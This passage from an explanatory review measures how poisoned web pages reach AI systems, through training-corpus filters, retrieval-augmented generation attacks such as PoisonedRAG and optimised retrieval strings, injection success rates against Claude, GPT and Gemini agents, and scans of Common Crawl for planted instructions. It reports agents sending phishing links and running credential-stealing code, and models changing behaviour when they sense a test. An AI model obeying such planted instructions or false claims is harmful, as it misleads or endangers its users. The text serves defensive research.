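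They then reloaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them held a separate embedded page, which text extraction does not read. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but this was Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, and none of it came from an advertiser. The test did not cover sponsored articles or adverts that a site's owner places directly, because the owner controls what appears in them.

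Some developers have a model rewrite pages before training, and a test of this against poisoned text gave a mixed result. Graf and colleagues took 257 to 310 poisoned documents for each of the four attacks in the 2024 experiments on persistent poisoning. All the host pages had already passed the quality filters. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rephrase every paragraph, then checked how much of the planted text was left.

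| Planted content | What had to survive | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense backdoor | trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| Backdoor for repeating private text | the repeated passage | 1.0% |
| Backdoor for harmful requests | the trigger | 6.7% |
| False or biased claim | the claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting nearly eliminates poison that depends on an exact string, because the rewriting model replaces strange text with normal sentences. An accurate paraphrase preserves a planted claim because the claim is already a normal sentence. The harmful answers in the third attack also survived in 70% of documents, but without the trigger they no longer taught a model trained on them a backdoor.

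If a developer trained only on rewritten text, an attacker planting claims would need to try about 50% more pages, or roughly 285,000, to get 250 inclusions. An attacker planting the nonsense backdoor would need to try more than 15 million. The survival rate may understate how much rewriting weakens claims, because only 34.3% of documents kept both the claim and its question-and-answer form, and layout affected the results of Graf's training runs. Graf and colleagues did not test this by training a model on the rewritten documents.

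### Other pipelines and other corpora

The full Dolma 3 build kept a smaller share of documents than the HalfLife simulation, whose filters passed 5.5%. The build began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Filtering by form, language and source cut these to about 38.8 billion, removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, and the final mix used 3.15 billion, or 1.2% of the original number. The two rates measure different things, because the raw collection includes pages in every language and many copies of the same page from different years, and deleting a spare copy does not remove its text from the corpus. When copies were nearly identical, the makers kept the most recent one. This can preserve a newly planted comment, but it also gives a site owner who deletes the comment some chance of getting the clean version into the corpus.

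Other developers start from different material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 245 billion raw pages from a selected part of Common Crawl and from commercial suppliers. Removing exact duplicates left 97 billion. Later filters varied by subject, and mathematical pages did not have to pass a quality classifier. An attacker's odds of getting a page included would depend on the supplier and the topic, so a single probability cannot describe such a corpus.

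Evidence from other pipelines comes from tools that people use to publish bad text and sabotage AI training. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied several of them, including Poison Fountain, a service that generates readable text and code with deliberate errors, and Nepenthes, a tarpit that wastes a crawler's time with an endless maze of generated pages. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three sites running such tools. It stored no such text from five other sites, for reasons including a block on AI crawlers and a limit on requests.

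The researchers rebuilt the filtering pipelines of three open corpora, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, and measured how much text survived each one.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages stored by Common Crawl | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Text already accepted into FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

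The same prose was about 500 times as likely to survive C4's pipeline as DCLM-baseline's. DCLM-baseline also rejected nearly all the text that FineWeb had accepted, so its rejection of the prose is not evidence that it detects errors well. In FineWeb and C4, Poison Fountain's prose survived more often than unfiltered pages mainly because only 28% of the unfiltered pages were in English, not because these pipelines favour false text. Most of the rejected prose failed a single rule about the form of its words, which genuine technical documentation failed even more often.

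Code received even less scrutiny. The pipeline for StarCoder2, an open code model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Human reviewers found defects in 66.5% of the poisoned code before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. This result applies only if somebody uploads the code to a public repository, since StarCoder2 was not built from web pages.

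Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also found one planted page in a released corpus, FineWeb. Common Crawl had captured 53 Nepenthes pages in time for FineWeb. The researchers searched the FineWeb text from two crawls, which had captured 36 of those pages, so the one they found gives a survival rate of 2.8%, close to the 3.0% that their rebuilt pipeline predicted. A single page is weak support for a rate, but it confirms that text from a live sabotage site can pass through every stage. HalfLife has no comparable check.

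People who control a whole page can influence its survival far more than people who leave a comment. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues changed one formatting feature of a tarpit page, its survival rate in the FineWeb pipeline varied between 16.4% and 91.9%. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) found that changing only the style would reverse the decision of FineWeb's educational-quality filter for about 7% of documents. By contrast, when Graf and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise comments in response to the filters' results, survival did not rise significantly, probably because these filters judge the page as a whole and a commenter supplies only a few dozen of its words. The 5.5% pass rate in HalfLife should therefore not be applied to an attacker who owns the site.

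Commercial spam tests curation on a much larger scale, because spammers have filled parts of the web for their own reasons. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, sampled Chinese text and sorted its frequent words and phrases (tokens) by subject. Their percentages are shares of tokens with at least three Chinese characters, not of pages. In Common Crawl's 2026 snapshot, 79.5% of these tokens were pollution, mostly from pornography. Across 11 open Chinese corpora, the share ranged from 83.4% in OSCAR to 0.5% in WuDao. It was below 1% in five corpora whose makers had collected Chinese text specifically, relied on trusted sources or filtered for quality.

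Careful curation can remove most familiar kinds of spam, though some remained in every corpus. Pornography and gambling pages have a distinctive vocabulary, which makes them easier to filter than a false claim in ordinary prose. The corpora also differ so much that inclusion rates for English are a poor guide to those for other languages. Graf and colleagues expect languages with little online text to be especially exposed, because an attacker can supply a larger share of that text.

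## Laboratory tests of poisoned pages at retrieval time

Text planted for training has to get through a crawl and a set of filters once. A page aimed at live retrieval has to succeed again with every question. The search system must hold the page in its index, select it for that question and pass it to a model, which must then believe the page's claim or obey its instruction. The attacker's chance of success on one question is the product of three probabilities:

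P(success) = P(indexed) × P(retrieved | indexed) × P(adopted | retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that", and "adopted" means that the model repeats a false claim as true or carries out an instruction. Suppose the index holds the Larkwell page, and the search system retrieves it for one in five questions about jugs and lead. If the model then repeats the claim half the time but obeys the instruction only 2% of the time, the claim will appear in 10% of answers and the instruction will take effect in 0.4%. (These figures are invented.)

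The chance of retrieval depends on the question, and the chance of adoption depends on what else the system has retrieved, so multiplying a retrieval rate from one experiment by an adoption rate from another can give a badly wrong estimate. Nearly all laboratory tests set P(indexed) to one, because researchers add the poisoned text to the collection themselves. Many also set P(retrieved | indexed) to one by giving the text straight to the model, so they measure only adoption.

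### The first attacks and what they assumed

Greshake and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection in 2023. They showed that instructions in outside content could take over Microsoft's Bing Chat and several applications they had built on GPT-4. Their attacker needs no access to the model or the user's conversation and only has to write something the model will later read. They did not measure how often an ordinary search would retrieve that text.

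PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2024, plants false passages instead of instructions. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds passages supporting that answer to the database the system searches. In one version, the attacker knows nothing about the rest of the database, the retriever (the program that selects passages) or the language model. In a stronger version, the attacker has access to the retriever's parameters. In both, the attacker must know the question in advance and be able to write to the database.

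In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the attacker add text to whatever the user types, so the attacker does not need to know the question. Someone who only publishes web pages cannot do this, but one of the paper's comparisons is still relevant. Instructions added to the query succeeded 46% of the time on average when the database was clean, and 98% when it contained passages supporting the attacker's answer. Without those passages, the model often answered from the correct text it had retrieved and ignored the instruction.

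### Getting the text retrieved

Chang, Bao and colleagues argue in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) that most earlier injection tests skipped the hardest step, which is getting the poisoned text retrieved. In some tests, the user asked about the latest email, which was the poisoned one. Others used a collection with only one malicious text, or required the user's question to contain special words. Chang and colleagues released the study as a preprint in January 2026 and later published it through USENIX, a computing association that runs a major security conference.

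Researchers tested retrievers that use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. These retrievers return the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. The researchers used 11 public collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents, and 100 questions from each. For each question, they added one malicious text and checked whether it appeared among the top five results.

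The retriever never returned a plain malicious instruction on any of the collections. An order to a language model has little in common with a question about tax or medicine, so ordinary documents always ranked higher. Chang and colleagues then used an automated search to find a short string that made the retriever rate the malicious text as relevant to a chosen question. With strings of five to ten tokens, the retriever returned the text almost every time on seven collections. On two harder collections, strings of about 15 tokens typically got it returned more than 80% of the time. Finding a string cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per question with commercial embedding models.

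That price is for an attacker who knows which embedding model the target uses. In a test on financial questions, strings tuned to OpenAI's model put the malicious text in its top five results 90% of the time. Strings tuned to seven other models did so between 0% and 30% of the time when tested on OpenAI's model. An attacker could prepare several versions of a page, but the experiment allowed only one malicious text per question.

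The attack's success depended on how well the honest documents matched the question, because a poisoned text has to outrank the fifth-best of them. Chang and colleagues measured the similarity between the question and that document on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On a medical collection where the similarity averaged about 0.64, the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, the similarity averaged 0.75 for questions on which the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those on which it failed. The size of the collection made no visible difference to the attack's success.

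### From retrieval to action

Chang and colleagues also tested how the malicious text affected the model's response. In simple question answering with open models, one malicious document made the model give a fixed answer to between 10% and 100% of questions, depending on the model and the collection. They then built email assistants on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and gave them a real archive of company email. They asked ten ordinary questions about the archive, planted one malicious email per question and repeated each experiment five times.

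The table compares the attack's success when the assistant received the malicious text directly with its success when the assistant had to retrieve the text. The retrieval figures are for the version of the attack that produced the closest match to the question.

| What the email told the assistant to do | GPT-4o, given directly | GPT-4o, retrieved | GPT-4o-mini, given directly | GPT-4o-mini, retrieved |
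|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 4% | 16% | 0% | 4% |
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | 100% | 98% | 44% | 84% |
| Run a program that steals login keys | 2% | 2% | 4% | 22% |
| The same, in a system of several agents | 58% | 80% | 54% | 36% |

Retrieval worked in at least 98% of cases for every figure that involved it, so the differences between the rows come almost entirely from the model and the system around it. GPT-4o hardly ever ran the program when it handled the whole task alone, but it did so in most trials when several agents shared the work, perhaps because the agent that executed the code received only a request from another agent and not the email behind it. Tests that gave the text to the model directly underestimated the full attack's success rate for GPT-4o in the multi-agent system and overestimated it for GPT-4o-mini.

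An older and much simpler method also got the email retrieved every time in four of the five experiments, so the results do not show that an attacker needs the optimised string. The rates are imprecise because each experiment used only ten questions. The 58% for GPT-4o, for example, has a standard deviation of 18 points across the five repeats. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently to the same email.

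### When correct passages compete

Adding correct passages to a collection should protect it if strong competition makes it harder for an attacker's passages to be retrieved. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 13 attacks in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They used 15 datasets: five standard question-answering collections and two larger versions of each, made by adding a medium or large number of passages that contained the correct answers. The system retrieved five passages per question and used GPT-4o-mini to answer. An attack succeeded if the system gave the attacker's chosen answer, which it never did for these questions without an attack.

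The table gives average success rates across the five collections for three of the attacks.

| Planted text | Original collections | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passages (PoisonedRAG) | 76% | 23% | 6% |
| Instructions to give the attacker's answer | 95% | 21% | 7% |
| False passages presenting the true answer as outdated | 94% | 55% | 25% |

Most of the fall comes from retrieval. Zhang, Xin and colleagues scored retrieval on a scale where 1 means the retriever returned all the poisoned passages and nothing else. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the score for PoisonedRAG fell from 0.96 to 0.48 and then to 0.19 as they added correct passages to the collection. In the original collection, the top five results for most questions contained only one correct passage, so false ones could easily take the other four places.

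Correct passages also reduced the effect of poison that the system did retrieve. When the researchers let it retrieve more passages from the expanded collections, it retrieved more poison, but most attacks became no more successful because it retrieved more correct passages too. The exception was the attack that presented the true answer as outdated. On the medium version of Natural Questions, this attack had a slightly lower retrieval score than PoisonedRAG (0.40 against 0.48) but succeeded on 50% of questions, compared with 11% for PoisonedRAG. A passage that explains away the correct answer can evidently persuade a model even when the retrieved text also contains that answer.

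These results help quantify the effect of a data void. Asking about the Larkwell is like searching the original collections, or something even easier for an attacker to poison. Asking whether filter jugs in general remove lead is closer to searching the large expansion. But the expansions may overstate how much protection honest pages provide on the web, because the researchers added only correct passages that closely matched the questions. Honest web pages are often vague, out of date or about something slightly different.

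The more recent *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted one false document per question, which contained no instruction and told an invented story about why the accepted answer had changed. The attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS MARCO, depending on which of four small open models wrote the answer. The full collections hold between 2.7 million and 8.8 million documents, but the main experiments indexed only about 120 honest passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS MARCO. The 91% was therefore measured with almost no competition from honest passages. Success was lowest on MS MARCO, where the most honest passages were indexed, but the collections differ in other ways, so this pattern alone does not prove that competition caused the difference.

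Some features of real assistants may also make attacks harder. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that attacks worked less well in conversations, where the system rewrote the user's latest question using the earlier ones before searching. Google's AI search features likewise write their own queries, so a page prepared for one exact question may not match the query the system runs. A system that retrieved passages only when needed was also harder to attack.

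### Believing a claim and obeying an instruction

A poisoned page can contain instructions to the model or false claims, and resisting them takes different abilities. To resist an instruction, the model has to recognise that a web page has no authority to direct its work, which requires no knowledge of the page's subject. Resisting a false claim means judging whether it is true, usually with little more than the retrieved pages to go on. The model also can't simply distrust those pages, because retrieval is meant to supply facts that it lacks or has wrong.

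The 2025 benchmark offers some evidence that resistance to injected instructions does not bring equal resistance to false passages. Zhang, Xin and colleagues ran the attacks on ten models, using Natural Questions. Injected instructions succeeded 65% of the time against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and between 83% and 94% of the time against the other nine. PoisonedRAG's false passages succeeded 56% of the time against Claude, in a range from 54% to 76% across the models, and GPT-4o did slightly better than Claude. Claude's advantage was also smaller against passages that presented the true answer as outdated, which misled it on 79% of questions, compared with 85% to 95% for the others.

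These models are now old, and the four in the *ToxicRAG* experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer. A current frontier model has learned more facts and may be better at detecting when a passage contradicts the others, but these advantages help least with claims that nobody else has written about. A model that never followed injected instructions could ignore the Larkwell page's instruction to recommend the jug and still tell the user that the jug removes all lead. Developers' published injection rates, which have fallen a good deal, measure only how often models follow such instructions.

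### How often current agents obey injected instructions

An obedience rate means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt later attempts to earlier results, and whether the developer's safeguards were on. Safeguards here are protections added around the model, separate from its training. Tests of two Claude models from late 2025 and early 2026 show how much these details matter. Anthropic published the browser results for Claude Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6 from the model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes test results for a new model.

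| Model and setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, web browser | 100 per environment, adaptive | off | 8.0% |
| Opus 4.5, web browser | 100 per environment, adaptive | on, improved version | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | on | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | off | 0% |

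The two sets of rates measure different things, so the higher figures for Opus 4.6 do not necessarily mean it was weaker than Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic gives the percentage of individual attacks that worked, which was 1.4%. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is higher than that. For Opus 4.6, the figures after 200 attempts give the chance that at least one of them has succeeded.

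The type of task mattered even more than the safeguards. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but an attacker with enough attempts usually succeeded when the model operated a computer through a graphical interface. The improved safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on the Opus 4.5 browser agent by more than four fifths, whereas an earlier version had lowered it only from 8.0% to 7.6%.

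As with Hu's backdoored agents, successes cluster in some scenarios, so repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if each attempt were independent. Within 200 attempts, 78.6% of attacks on Opus 4.6's graphical interface succeeded, whereas virtually all would have succeeded if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance. Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one strong attack, 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%.

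Newer models resist injection much better. Claude Opus 5 resisted it in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which cites the model's system card. In a Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says in the system card that Opus 5 improved more in injection resistance than in any other area of agent safety. However, even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of real situations, a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% could plausibly have produced no successes.

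Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that in OpenAI's tests GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, which are typed in, and 97.13% of indirect attacks, which arrive in outside content such as a web page. About one in 35 indirect attacks therefore succeeded. These figures don't show that GPT-6 Sol is weaker than Opus 5, because each company chose its own attacks and its own way of counting.

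Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has also failed at least one outside test. The security company PromptArmor built a benchmark around long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and *FrontierBreach* describes it as the only benchmark known to have produced a successful attack on that model. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but one successful attack is enough to show that the model isn't immune.

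None of these rates can be applied to later models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic has since released. The results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 show that a newer version can be strong in one setting and weak in another.

Which success rate applies to a poisoned web page depends on whether the attacker can test it before publishing. If an attacker posts a single untested page, many agents may read it, and the single-attempt rate is the best guide to the chance that the attack works on each reading. An attacker with an account on the same product can test many versions privately and publish only one that works. The rates after 100 or 200 attempts are then more relevant, provided that the product behaves the same way in the victim's task as in the attacker's test.

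### What closed collections leave out

Lu and colleagues say that their experiments assume an attacker who can write to the collection, and that they did not test whether any real system allows this. Closed collections have no equivalent of web indexing, where the probability that a page is indexed, P(indexed), is below one for a new site and falls to zero if the search company removes the page as spam.

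Search engines also rank pages differently from the retrievers in these experiments. Chang and colleagues tested only retrieval by embedding similarity, not systems that combine it with keyword search or use a second model to reorder the results. A commercial search engine can also use a site's history and the links it receives from other sites. The near-perfect retrieval rates therefore apply much more directly to document stores, such as company archives and mailboxes, than to Google's results. The experiments also don't test attackers who can edit a page that already ranks highly, and who might not need an optimised string.

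The choice of questions affects the results as much as the choice of retriever. In the benchmark and in *ToxicRAG*, researchers selected questions with known correct answers and aimed a separate attack at each one. Real users ask about the same thing in many ways. Nobody knows what share of their questions fall into data voids, so the benchmark's 76% and 6% for PoisonedRAG cannot be combined into a rate for the whole web.

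Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. In 43% of transcripts from automated behaviour audits, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. These audits were not injection tests, and cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changes behaviour. If a model is more suspicious of a web page when it suspects a test, laboratory tests will underestimate how often it obeys poisoned pages in real use. An invented shop or an implausible email could well make a model suspect a test.

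## Scans of the web for text aimed at AI systems

In the laboratory experiments, the researchers wrote the poison themselves. Other researchers have searched archived web pages, mostly in Common Crawl, for text that people have already published for AI systems to read. They mostly look for planted instructions, which tend to contain recognisable phrases.

### Separating attacks from articles about attacks

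In April 2026, Google reported on a search of several Common Crawl snapshots for phrases typical of prompt injection. Most matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles that explain how injection works, so the researchers had Gemini judge the intent of each match and whether it fitted the rest of the document, then reviewed the results by hand.

Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases in 1.2 billion pages, about half of the October 2025 snapshot, and then checked the matches through a mixture of automatic grouping and manual review. Of the 27,860 matching passages, 12,075 (43%) were real injections. That total includes all 5,408 matches in response headers, the technical information a server sends ahead of a page. The researchers counted these as real because such phrases have no normal use there. Of the remaining 22,452 matches, which were in ordinary page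 text, only about 30% were real.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*, a report that is the kind of page that causes false alarms. It describes a dozen real injections and opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow them. To classify the page correctly, a scanner has to recognise that text addressed to an AI system can be there to protect that system.

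Searching by header name causes similar errors. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study for the security company Signals Corps, examined the headers of 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot. It found 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI systems, but nearly all of them pointed agents to another resource, and only 30 attempted an injection. A detector that relied on header names would also have flagged 910 sites whose headers had nothing to do with AI.

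### How common planted instructions are

The 12,075 injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed in Common Crawl were on 9,676 pages:

9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 pages per million

That is about one page in 124,000. The study's overall total of 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages is higher because it includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The researchers searched these services only for pages containing the phrases, so the extra results can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

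Far fewer people are planting instructions than there are pages containing them. The 9,676 pages came from 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). An operator can put an instruction on every page of a site by adding one line to its settings. Much of the wording is also copied. In the combined data, 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections. The most common template appeared on 2,722 pages, and another on 1,463 pages at only two hosts.

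Site operators were responsible for 80.6% of the injections in Common Crawl. People who posted listings, such as job adverts, on someone else's platform wrote another 17.6%. The remaining 1.8% were in comments and other user posts, on 127 pages, or about one page in nine million. The HalfLife simulation modelled an attacker who posts through comment forms. Hardly anyone seems to be planting overt instructions that way, but a phrase search would not detect readable prose like HalfLife's simulated comments.

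An agent's chance of encountering an injection depends on which sites it visits. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and most concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million. Some subjects, including job listings and shopping, had higher rates even on some popular sites.

Some site owners also publish llms.txt, a file that gives language models information about a site. Attacks there are rare too, even though the file is written for AI systems. Andrews's company found injection attempts in the files of two sites out of 113,457. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covered 584,107 files and found injections in a few.

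All these counts are minimums. The phrase list that Khodayari and colleagues used can miss disguised wording, languages other than English and instructions inside images. A server could also show an injection only to visitors it recognises as AI agents. Andrews found 139 sites that returned a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. Andrews did not find that these sites were using the classification to deliver attacks.

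### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by aim. The table covers all three of their data sources, and one injection can have several aims.

| Aim | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
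| Change the output for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 10 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive instructions were requests for nonsense. Site owners who object to automated copying seem to have written many of them, and they are targeting the company collecting the text rather than a person using an assistant. The Larkwell seller's instruction would count as promotion, which makes up about a tenth of the total.

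Google found a similar mixture of pranks, search promotion, attempts to deter AI agents and harmless guidance on how to summarise a page. It saw few attempts to steal data, all unsophisticated. Some pages contained instructions for agents to delete files, but Google thought the example it published was unlikely to work. It repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google published no counts, so the increase could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 1,000 to 1,320. If its data are as concentrated as Khodayari's, a few large sites could account for the whole rise.

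Unit 42's data contain a larger share of dangerous instructions. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of the intents recorded, and attempts to get past AI content moderation made up 9.5%. Unit 42 does not give a total number of pages, so these shares don't show how common such instructions are per page. Plainly visible text accounted for 37.8% of the delivery methods in Unit 42's data, whereas about 70% of the injections in Khodayari's data were in places that browsers never display, and only 236 of the 15,387 were confirmed as visible. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that invisibility could help detectors find injections, but a detector that relied on it would miss many of Unit 42's cases.

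The security companies have also confirmed a few cases of apparent fraud. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. Unit 42 knows of no such attack that has worked against a real advertising system.

By July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* had documented two campaigns that combined planted instructions with efforts to rank highly in search results. In one, fake software documentation told agents to buy a $3 licence. The attacker had ten code repositories that linked to similar sites. When Zscaler gave 26 models a payment tool with no spending limit and sent them to the fake documentation, four paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency account had received real payments, but they were larger than the licence price, so they are not evidence that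 an agent had followed the instructions. One of the linked sites also appears in Unit 42's report, so the two companies' cases overlap.

The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when the official one was also supplied. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied. As in the laboratory tests with competing passages, a reliable page in the context let the model check the false claim.

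### How long planted instructions stay online

To estimate how long injections last, Khodayari and colleagues checked the Internet Archive for older copies of their 9,676 Common Crawl pages. They found copies of between 89% and 95% of the pages at each date. Injections appeared in 93.1% of the copies from three months before the October 2025 snapshot, 77.3% of those from six months before and 65.8% of those from twelve months before.

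These percentages are easy to mistake for survival rates. The study started from pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so it could not include one that somebody had posted in January and deleted in June. Suppose that 100 pages carry an injection permanently, and that each month another 100 pages add one and remove it a month later. A scan on any day would find 200 pages, and half of them would have had the injection a year earlier. Yet of the 1,300 pages that carried one at some point during the year, 1,200 would have kept it for only a month. (These figures are invented.)

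In January 2026, the researchers also reopened the pages that had injections in the body, to see whether a browser would display them. Of these 4,608 injections, 34% had gone after roughly three months, in some cases because a listing had closed or a form had changed. Injections in the body probably disappear faster than average, since a job advert expires sooner than a site-wide header. Even so, the loss suggests much shorter lifetimes than the backward-looking figures do.

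### How page format affects obedience

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections they found had any effect. They chose 100 with different wording, took one page for each and asked 13 models to summarise it. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. An injection counted as successful if the model followed it instead of summarising the page. The last column of the table gives the success rate excluding trials that produced no usable answer.

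| What the model received | Obeyed | No usable answer | Obeyed, among usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Plain text probably does worst because converting a page to it removes the evidence that an instruction was hidden. The page's code shows whether a sentence sits in a programmer's comment or in an element that the browser will not display. In plain text, the sentence looks like any other. If the Larkwell's seller had hidden the instruction from human readers, a model given the code would have a reason to distrust it, but in plain text the instruction might simply appear between the claim about lead and the price.

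Khodayari and colleagues warn that the rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because these formats are long, and some pages exceeded a model's input limit and were never read. Leaving out the failed trials barely changes the comparison, as the last column shows. That correction may be too small, because small models were the most sensitive to long inputs and also followed injections most often, at 8.0% in plain text. But if models had followed the injection in 8% of the failed HTML trials, the overall HTML rate would still have been only about 2.7%. Page format therefore seems to have a real effect, though its exact size is uncertain.

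Any instruction in the sample from a response header would have reached the models only in the raw format. The plain-text rate may therefore understate the rate for injections the model could read. Of the four formats, the structured snapshot offered the best compromise, with a success rate close to HTML's and far fewer failures.

The larger open models and the two closed ones, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed between 2.4% and 3.4% of injections in plain text. The closed models flagged the injection in 25.1% of all their trials, compared with 4.8% for the small models. In six trials, a model flagged the injection but still followed it.

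These rates are lower than many of the laboratory success rates, but people who write real injections have mostly copied stock phrases, whereas laboratory attackers often refine their text against a particular model. The trials also gave every distinct wording equal weight, however many pages it appeared on, and tested only summaries. Multiplying 3.9% by eight pages per million would therefore not give the rate at which browsing agents are hijacked.

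Whether a model follows instructions in a web page can also depend on the user's request. In October 2026, Andrews tested Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on pages with instructions in their headers. The models did not act on the instructions by default, but they did in seven of nine runs when the user had told them to follow the site's directions.

### What phrase searches miss in training data

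Scans of Common Crawl for attacks on browsing agents also cover material that developers train on. The injections they found are a much smaller problem for training than for agents, because training involves no user task to hijack. About 45% of the injections in Khodayari's Common Crawl data were in response headers, which text extraction leaves out. Instructions in the body of a page can remain in the extracted text, but none of these scans traced the flagged pages into a finished corpus.

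Phrase searches are worst at finding false claims in fluent prose, which pose a greater threat to training but contain no telltale wording. If the Larkwell's seller deleted the sentence addressed to AI systems, every scan described here would miss the page and its claim about lead. Adding "removes all lead" to the list of phrases would also flag honest reviews, laboratory reports and articles debunking the claim. A scanner would need independent evidence about the jug to tell them apart, which a data void lacks. For the same reason, phrase searches also miss propaganda sites that publish ordinary-looking news articles.

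Backdoors are also hard to find, because the attacker chooses the trigger and it need not resemble an instruction, so a defender has no phrase to search for. Eight pages per million is a minimum for overt, mostly English instructions. It doesn't cover pages carrying false claims or backdoor text, which could be far more common.

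## Audits of deployed chatbots and what they reveal about the route

Researchers can ask a chatbot about a false claim to see whether it repeats the claim. This works even when the claim is written in ordinary prose, which a phrase search cannot find. These audits test finished products, including the private filters and search rankings that laboratory experiments leave out. But an answer looks much the same whether the claim came through training data or live retrieval, and several published accounts of such cases have named the wrong route.

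### Four tests of the route

The most direct test is to ask the same question with web search on and then with it off. Suppose a chatbot repeats the Larkwell page's claim about lead in 40% of answers with search and 10% without. Retrieval accounts for the difference. Training on the seller's page doesn't necessarily account for the remaining 10%, because a model that has never met the Larkwell may guess that a filter jug removes lead. The auditor therefore also asks, with search off, about a made-up jug that nobody has written about. If the model makes the same claim about that jug 8% of the time, the two effects are:

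Retrieval: 40% − 10% = 30 percentage points

Training: 10% − 8% = 2 percentage points

(These figures are invented.)

Dates provide a second test. If a claim first appeared online after a model's knowledge cutoff, the point at which its training data ends, the model cannot have learned it in pretraining. An older claim could have come from either pretraining or live retrieval.

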